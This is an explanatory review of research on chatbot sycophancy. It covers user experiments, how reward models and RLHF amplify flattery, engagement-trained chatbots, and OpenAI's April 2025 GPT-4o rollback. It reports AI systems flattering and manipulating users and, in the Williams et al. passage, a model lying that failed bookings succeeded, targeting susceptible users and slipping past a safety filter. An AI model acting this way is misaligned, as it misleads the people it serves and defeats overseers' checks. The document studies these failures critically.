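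This reply is weaker if the product changes what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) supports leaving the choice to users in its title finding. But it also reports that the share of participants who preferred AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent after a month of daily conversations, and that the shift was larger among those assigned personal rather than impersonal topics. Participants may have learned that chatbots are good listeners, or the habit may have created the preference.

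The reflective self is not always the better judge, although Kleinberg's model assumes it is. People can feel guilty about harmless pleasures, such as an hour spent chatting about football. A company could ask people what they want from a chatbot before they start using it, and again after several weeks without it. That would give a fairer answer than asking while they are using it daily, but the test would require some customers to stop using the product.

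## Flattering answers and whether users reward them

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. It might raise users' approval without benefiting anyone, and several large experiments since 2025 have tested whether users reward it.

### Flattery, support and honest agreement

A chatbot can agree with a user without flattering them. If a student's proof is correct, the chatbot should say so. Warmth and politeness are matters of tone, which is separate from flattery. A chatbot can kindly tell a man that he owes his brother an apology, or coldly confirm his theory that the neighbours are spying on him. Encouragement becomes sycophantic only when it overstates the case. If a new writer's story opens well, saying so is encouragement, but telling her that a weak draft is ready for publishers could lead to months of rejections.

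Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, treat the difference between support and flattery as one of degree. Their scale describes how a chatbot might answer someone in a dispute with a colleague or friend. A critical reply questions the user's view, and a neutral one takes no side. An affirmative reply offers limited, polite support. A sycophantic reply takes the user's side and praises them, and a hyper-sycophantic one glorifies them. About 1,000 people read replies written to fit these levels and rated how sycophantic each one seemed. The ratings rose along the scale, with an especially large jump between affirmative and sycophantic replies. People can apparently tell support from flattery, at least in replies addressed to someone else.

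### Why published rates differ

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. Some test whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. Others test whether it endorses something the user has done or accepts a doubtful assumption in the user's question. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran many of these tests on one model, OpenAI's GPT‑5.4‑mini. They tested it with no special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and with instructions to do the reverse.

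| Behaviour | Default | Told to be objective | Told to flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's stated view on a survey question | 71.7% | 54.8% | 89.5% |
| Validates the user in a social situation | 78.4% | 50.1% | 94.3% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the situation | 50.5% | 20.3% | 71.6% |
| Tells both sides of the same dispute that they are not at fault | 24.6% | 19.4% | 62.7% |
| Gives work a better review after the user says they like it | 94.7% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
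| Ends with a wrong answer after repeated challenges | 40.4% | 18.1% | 91.3% |

The default model scores anywhere from 25 to 95 per cent, depending on the test. The ranking can change too, as the default model adjusted its reviews to please the user slightly more often than the version instructed to flatter. The score that indicates no bias also differs between tests. A model that matches the user's view half the time on a question with two possible answers shows no bias, but one that tells both sides of the same quarrel that they are not at fault half the time is badly inconsistent. Rates from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same test.

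### How often chatbots side with users

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in Science in March 2026 by Myra Cheng and colleagues, is the best-known comparison between chatbots and people. The 2025 preprint lists the 11 models tested: GPT‑5 and GPT‑4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, three of Meta's Llama models, two from Mistral, DeepSeek‑V3 and Qwen2.5. The researchers counted how often each model endorsed something the user had done or was thinking of doing.

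On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's conduct 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 per cent higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although the community had decided that every one of these posters had. On 6,560 statements that mentioned harmful acts, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time. The Decoder describes one exchange in which a user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT‑4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

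Cheng and colleagues' headline figure is that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from the human rate of zero on the Reddit posts. If so, the models endorsed users in about 87 per cent of the general advice cases, not the 58 per cent that a relative increase would give.

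Two choices in the method affect how well these rates reflect ordinary advice. The researchers excluded answers that took no explicit position, so for the median model only 885 of the 3,027 general questions counted. The preprint reports the same pattern with other ways of counting. On the Reddit posts, the models could give only a verdict for or against the poster, without the qualifications that a normal reply might contain.

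### What a flattering reply does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they were the person at fault in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum, and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. One of these also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

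| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI adviser | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got flattering replies with those who got disapproving ones. The effects were smaller but still present when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew more about the dispute than the chatbot did. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattering ones.

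A friendly tone made no measurable difference to either judgement, so making a chatbot less warm would probably not fix the problem. Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not help either. They trusted it less than a reply attributed to a human, but it swayed them just as much. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

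Participants nonetheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and trusted the model 6 to 9 per cent more. In the live chat, they were also 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Some described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

But the alternative chatbot in the live chat was unusually hostile. The researchers instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. They didn't include a neutral version because, when they tried one, people often took its replies as approval. The result shows that people prefer a chatbot that sides with them to one that condemns them, but not how much of that preference came from enjoying praise and how much from disliking being condemned.

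### Flattery against a neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people that compared a flattering version of GPT‑4o with one that presented several perspectives and took no side. GPT‑4o affirmed people so readily that the researchers had to pass its neutral answers through the model a second time to remove leftover validation.

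In one study, 592 people each had one conversation about a personal problem. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further. The researchers did not test whether this expectation grows with use.

The researchers did track satisfaction over time. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and asked those with a chatbot to hold 12 conversations in three weeks. At the end, users of the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral version. They spent no less time with other people, but they felt better understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on and were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends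 and family. The differences are small, but the participants were a cross-section of American adults, not people who had sought out a companion app.

In the last of the five studies, a majority chose to continue with the flattering chatbot, and most of them said it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They can't have chosen it only to escape criticism, since the alternatives included a neutral chatbot.

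### When flattery stops paying

More flattery does not always bring more approval. In Yu and Rau's experiment, trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or affirmative replies and fell once the chatbot became sycophantic. The fall was clearest in disputes about work. In conflicts over personal relationships, participants tolerated more flattery and found the most extreme level warmer than the one below it. This may explain why Ibrahim's participants, who were discussing their own personal problems, liked the flattering chatbot much more.

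Naveed and Fain looked at the question from the position of a company with a product already on sale. They assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of GPT‑5.4‑mini: the default, an objective version, a mild flatterer and a strong flatterer. Half the participants discussed topics such as a four-day working week, and the other half got feedback on emails they had written. In the discussions, the objective version scored lower than the default for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5), respect and trust. Neither flattering version did significantly better than the default on any of these measures. The default was already quite sycophantic, which seems to have left little room for extra flattery to raise the scores.

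This fits the finding by Conlon and Schwardmann that people liked a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than a standard one. It also means that a company could probably remove the most obvious flattery without losing users' goodwill, but would lose some with a blunter model. However, the objective version's poor ratings may be partly due to its tone, which the instructions changed along with its willingness to disagree. A model that disagreed more gracefully might have been rated higher. The emails were equally good whichever version people had used.

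Some users object to flattery once they recognise it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. People spotted sycophancy by noticing that every answer began with compliments, or by asking the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed. One founder gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas, found that it approved of all of them, and moved to Grok, a rival chatbot. Another user said they had abandoned a project after realising that their confidence in it was based on ChatGPT's praise.

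Most responses were less drastic. Users wrote standing instructions telling the chatbot to challenge them, or learned to skip the compliments. Many users, including some coping with trauma or isolation, liked the behaviour. A rough keyword count found positive feelings about it in about 10 per cent of the discussions, about the same share as serious concern. The forum can't show how common any of these reactions are among ChatGPT's users, because people who have never noticed the flattery have no reason to post about it.

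Noshin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which sycophancy from a very friendly chatbot lowered trust because the combination seemed insincere. How flattery affects approval therefore seems to depend on whether users recognize it as flattery, which is easier with a business plan or a medical fact than with a quarrel the chatbot has heard only one side of.

### How users rated real conversations

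Sharma and colleagues studied private Claude conversations rather than laboratory participants, who know that researchers are watching them. They had a Claude model grade each conversation for its potential to distort the user's thinking or actions. Where the user's beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, which was much more common than invented facts. Typically, a user described a suspicion or a grand spiritual calling, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and the user returned with a larger claim.

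The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. A company that looked only at its average across all conversations would miss this difference, because most of those conversations would be about programming.

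The researchers also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations. Users gave high ratings to those with distorting potential, but not in every case where harm seemed to have followed. Ratings were still above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but far below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Users evidently gave low ratings when they recognised the harm and high ratings when a conversation had misled them without their knowledge.

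This evidence is observational and each rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. But it suggests that a company can't rely on ratings to warn it about sycophancy. The share of rated conversations with distorting potential also rose during 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

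### Scores for models released in 2026

Yu and Rau independently compared ten more recent models. They gave each model 20 real conflicts from workplaces and a Reddit forum, and collected five replies to each conflict. All ten models then graded the replies on a seven-point questionnaire about excessive agreement and praise.

| Sycophancy | Models |
|---|---|
| Highest (averages above 4.3) | GLM‑5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Doubao‑Seed‑1.8 |
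| Middle to high | Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek‑V4, Qwen3.6‑Plus |
| Low to middle | GPT‑5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 |
| Lowest | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Replies to personal conflicts were more sycophantic than replies to work conflicts, as in the Claude data. The ranking is more reliable than the scores, because AI graders reproduced the order of Yu and Rau's five levels but differed from people in how severely they marked. A high score also does not prove a commercial decision, and the study did not measure whether users preferred the models with the highest scores.

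OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. The same tests found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, Anthropic's term for answers with the opposite fault of being too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A user who wants help with a reasonable plan would be right to dislike such replies. A developer that measures only sycophancy could lower a model's sycophancy score by making its replies needlessly negative.

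### From stated preference to revenue

None of these experiments recorded whether people chose to return to a flattering chatbot. Cheng and colleagues asked participants, immediately after they had used the model, how likely they would be to use it again. The 13 per cent difference in the live chat was about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale, and it does not mean 13 per cent more visits. First impressions can also fade, as in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the warm chatbots lost much of their advantage by the end.

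The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues does not fill the gap. Its participants returned 12 times, but the researchers paid them for taking part and added a $10 bonus for completing every session, which gave them a reason to return even to a chatbot they found dull. About 84 per cent completed every session, and the dropout rate was no different for the flattering chatbot.

Naveed and Fain observed one form of engagement, the number of exchanges in each conversation. It averaged 3.4 in the policy discussions and did not differ significantly between the chatbot versions, even though satisfaction did. The researchers assigned short tasks, so this is weak evidence about how long people talk to a chatbot when they choose to discuss something personal, such as a divorce.

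Even if flattery were proven to increase return visits, its effect on revenue would depend on how the chatbot earns money. No participant in these experiments had to pay for the chatbot they preferred or decide whether to leave it for a competitor. The research therefore supports the claim that people often like being flattered, but it doesn't estimate F, the revenue a company would lose by making its chatbot more candid.

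## How user feedback trains a model to flatter

If people rate flattering answers highly and a company trains its chatbot on those ratings, the chatbot learns to flatter more, even if nobody at the company asked for that.

### From a click to a reward

A company may pay raters to compare two answers to the same prompt, or it may use its customers' thumbs-up clicks and choices. Either way, people rate only a tiny share of what a chatbot writes, so developers score the rest with a reward model, a second model that predicts people's ratings.

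For choices between two answers, the usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns each answer a reward r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If people choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60 per cent of the time, the formula sets the flattering answer's reward about 0.41 higher than the candid one's. It ignores their reasons for choosing, so an answer can gain as much reward from pleasing people as from helping them.

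### How a small difference in reward becomes a habit

Suppose a company combines a quality score with an approval score:

R = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.7 for quality and 0.3 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the reward gives approval a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w, the candid answer's total is 0.7 − 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.3w. The flattering answer gets the higher reward when w is above about 0.29.

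If training simply selected the best answer, the model would switch from never flattering to always flattering at that point. In practice developers penalise the model for moving far from where it started, partly because unrestrained training tends to produce odd text that exploits faults in the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this standard arrangement, in which training maximises

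average reward − (1/β) × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's answers have shifted from the starting model's. A larger β means a weaker penalty. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βR) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With only two possible answers, this gives

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × (R_flattering − R_candid))

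Suppose the starting model flatters 20 per cent of the time, which is odds of one to four.

| Weight on approval (w) | Reward advantage of flattery | Flattering answers, β = 20 | Flattering answers, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.06 | 7% | 1% |
| 0.3 | +0.01 | 23% | 29% |
| 0.4 | +0.08 | 55% | 93% |
| 0.5 | +0.15 | 83% | over 99% |

When β is 50, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 increases flattery's advantage by only 0.07 but raises the share of flattering answers from 29 to 93 per cent. The values of β are invented, and real training only approximates the formula.

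The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters. If it did so once in a thousand tries, a weight of 0.4 would raise the share of flattering answers to about 5 per cent, not 93. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has very little flattery to amplify if the starting model is confident in its answer whatever the user believes.

### What people's choices reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, provided early evidence that preference data favour agreement. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. They used GPT‑4 to describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently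 among the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

The same researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, although on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45 per cent of the time. The bare corrections therefore probably scored badly in part because they gave less detail.

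Training against this reward model had mixed results. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when Sharma, Tong and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of several answers from an earlier model, other forms decreased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixture. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more likely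 to correct some of a user's mistakes and to agree with others.

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for agreeable answers is not necessarily a preference for flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable answers were and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred and subtracted the share in which the less agreeable one was.

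| Dataset | Who chose | Overall margin for agreement | Margin when a moral or personal claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three, and the margins were often largest where the user was right. This is good evidence against a general preference for flattery. The margins could still be harmful, because training can amplify a small difference in reward, and the Chatbot Arena figure for mistaken moral and personal claims isn't small.

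That figure matters for companies that train models on their customers' clicks. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is likely to believe any mistake in it. Chatbot Arena voters rate answers to their own prompts, as do chatbot users who click thumbs-up. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle whether the conjecture is right.

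### Training on customers' reactions

In one such experiment, published by Meta as *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI user would add a heart to a reply. They then trained three chatbots, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with a weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent with a weight of 0.3. About one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the larger gain would amount to roughly three extra hearts in 10,000 messages.

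Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The chatbots' tone became bubblier. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so a model trained with too much weight on hearts learned to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to give refusals lower scores, including justified ones. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but a signal that penalises justified refusals would probably penalise some unwelcome advice too.

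The researchers chose hearts partly for a commercial reason. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. This correlation does not show that training a chatbot to collect hearts keeps more users.

Chai Research, whose app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, had already trained directly on engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted to raise the share of users still active after 30 days. Measuring that takes a month, during which the same people must keep using the same chatbot, so they used proxy labels, quick substitutes that a computer can extract from chat records. The simplest label counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message after it. Other labels recorded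 whether the user had asked for a different reply or given a high star rating.

The chatbot ran on GPT‑J, an open model that Chai had adapted using novels. In the main tests, GPT‑J generated four candidate replies to each message, a small reward model trained on the proxy labels scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. Chai did not retrain GPT‑J with reinforcement learning. Over about twelve hours, it compared the average conversation length of users who had this system with that of users who had GPT‑J alone. For the most promising versions, it then followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days.

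Conversations became up to 70 per cent longer, and retention rose by more than 30 per cent. These are relative increases, so a 30 per cent gain would raise a retention rate of 10 per cent to 13 per cent. The gains in conversation length grew steadily as the reward model was trained on more chats. These results are much stronger evidence about return visits than any of the laboratory studies of flattery, because the users were real customers and nobody paid them to come back.

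The study did not examine why the selected replies worked or whether users were better off. Chai's users came for entertainment, and some of the improvement may have been better storytelling. But under the simplest label, a reply that settles a user's problem and ends the conversation gets no credit, while a reply that ends on a cliffhanger or a worried question scores well if the user answers it.

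OpenAI trained GPT‑4o on its users' choices at a far larger scale, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their preferences into a training signal. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT‑4o trained heavily on these signals did not get much better at science or reasoning in internal tests. But usage rose, and one person who had worked on the model called the gain in daily active users a "wow" bump.

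Some staff warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another reward signal. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal limiting sycophancy. In December 2025 Altman nevertheless told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects.

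Much of this account comes from people inside the company, and GPT‑4o differed from earlier models in other ways that could have attracted users. Still, the account suggests that OpenAI saw a large commercial benefit in training on approval. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* relays a related report that engagement measures were taking precedence in OpenAI's post-training. It connects this with ChatGPT's tendency to end answers by suggesting several things to ask next. Chai's simplest label would also have rewarded this whenever a user took up a suggestion.

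### When only some users reward flattery

Average ratings can hide a group of users who reward harmful behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model over several rounds on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users who were tempted by drugs or violence liked being encouraged. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, the booking system failed, and users gave low ratings if they heard about the error. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the tempted users and telling the others that their failed bookings had gone through.

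The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users in the therapy-like setting responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations would have seen very little wrong.

Attempts to prevent this partly worked. Making safety examples up to 75 per cent of the training data did little to change the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This reduced the harm in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, which the filter often missed.

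The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers called some of their reactions unrealistic. It also gave the model clues about which users were susceptible. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later removed those clues in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained a model on conversations with simulated users and varied, from none to half, the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes. The community had blamed the poster in half of them.

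For every 10 percentage points added to the group's share, the model cleared blameworthy posters 3 to 4 points more often. With no such users in training, its behaviour stayed the same. The trained models distinguished between blameworthy and blameless posters as well as before, but they sided with both more often. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as endorsement of blameworthy posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 when they didn't.

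When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model flattered mostly the users who wanted flattery, much as in the 2024 experiment. So whether the harm falls on a few users or on everyone seems to depend on what the model can infer about them. In both studies, standard sycophancy tests largely missed the change.

Chatbots with a memory can often infer a good deal about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 existing models a short profile of the user just before a question, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points with no further training.

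### Remedies in training and what they cost

The simplest change is to put less weight on approval. In the business-plan example, the candid answer scores higher at any weight below 0.29. But a lower weight gives up some popularity. In Meta's test, the smaller weight increased hearts by about a third as much as the larger one. Ratings also contain useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI notes. No single weight suits every question. If the candid answer's quality score were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the flattering answer would score higher at weights above about 0.17. Quality scores are likely to be this close in personal advice, where quality is hard to judge.

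A company can also reweight the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend identifying the kinds of claim for which agreement is rewarded, then rebalancing the examples so that agreement does not dominate where users need correcting. Someone then has to decide when users are wrong, which is feasible for chemistry but often impossible for a quarrel that only one side has described.

Replacing human raters with AI judges does not avoid the problem. In the same study, a language model wrote grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, and some of these instructions explicitly rewarded agreement. Chatbots trained on 20 sets of these instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on instructions favouring the opposite values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. When they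 chose 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

Another approach subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked example, with a weight of 0.4, this penalty is 0.08, equal to flattery's advantage. The share of flattering answers then returns to 20 per cent but goes no lower, because the starting model already flattered that often.

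The penalty requires a program that can detect both when the chatbot agrees with the user, even by hint or omission, and when the user is mistaken. A crude detector would train the chatbot to contradict people who are right. The chatbot may also learn forms of flattery that the detector misses, as the booking chatbot learned to get around its veto.

Rating answers by their outcomes deals with the cause more directly. Liang and colleagues did this in their shopping experiment, where a simulation supplied the outcomes. A company that uses real outcomes has to wait for them and loses most of its data. It also has to work out which of perhaps several hundred replies made a user's month better or worse. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts. Williams and colleagues found that training became unstable when they tried to train over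 as many as ten steps of a conversation instead of one or two. Even if a company could use retention as the reward, it would be training its chatbot to bring people back, whether or not the earlier advice had helped them.

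## OpenAI's April 2025 update and its withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT‑4o that users had preferred in testing, then began withdrawing it four days later because it flattered users. OpenAI published a detailed account of how this happened on 2 May 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries published another in November, based on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

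### How OpenAI chose HH

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 after working at Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told the Times that this was controversial because OpenAI's researchers had cared about how impressive demonstrations were and did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

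Engineers built many versions of GPT‑4o from slightly different training recipes, aiming for better science, better coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

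Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tested HH in one of OpenAI's vibe checks. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

The update had scored well in tests and pleased users, but experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI said it had considered whether to withhold the update based on the experts' subjective impressions alone. It decided to launch "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

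### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. The company otherwise said little because it expected the change to be subtle.

Users noticed at once. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) described another user who jokingly proposed selling excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT called genius and suggested backing with $30,000. A third pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised their clarity and self-trust. These users were testing or mocking the model, but OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

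By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Willison (2025) compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added OpenAI's clarification that the old wording had not caused the problem. The fault came from training, so new instructions could only reduce it.

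On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began replacing HH with an earlier version of GPT‑4o. The process took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. That same Monday, the teams that worked on ChatGPT gathered in a makeshift war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to find out what had gone wrong.

### The causes OpenAI named

The update combined several changes, including better use of customer feedback, improved memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company believed that the combination of changes had weakened the primary signal that limited sycophancy.

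Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the primary signal rewards a candid answer 0.05 more than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's reward by 0.02. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.03. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.01, and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI was less sure that memory had contributed. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that a short profile of the user increased unwarranted agreement in existing models, which makes memory a more plausible contributor.

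The Times gives a simpler explanation, that staff found they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, agreed in a Reddit Q&A and said the flattery was unintentional.

OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it evaluated HH partly on the same kind of approval that had helped train it.

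Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. The update also violated OpenAI's own Model Spec, which had a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025).

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI's and the Times's accounts differ most on what the testers warned about. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. According to the Times, Model Behavior objected to excessive validation and set up a channel to discuss sycophancy.

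Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI admitted that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time, and they could have discussed it on Slack without listing it as a fault in their formal review of HH. The Times mentions the Slack channel before it describes the launch decision, but doesn't date the channel or say who read it. Those details matter because a manager has much less reason to stop a launch over "it feels slightly off" than over "it flatters people to keep them talking".

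The accounts also differ on what the A/B test found. OpenAI said that users liked the model. The Times reported that users liked it and also came back more often, which is a measure of engagement and more directly connected to revenue than approval is. OpenAI did not say that users came back more often, although it said such tests record patterns of use. Neither account gives the size of either gain.

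Each account has weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing mistake to its customers. The Times spoke to employees months later, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, when the outcome of the launch was known and families had begun to sue over GPT‑4o.

### The version that came back

The rollback restored a version from late March that staff called GG. OpenAI described GG's answers as more balanced, but according to the Times, GG was one of the updates Altman had already criticized. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes his post that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

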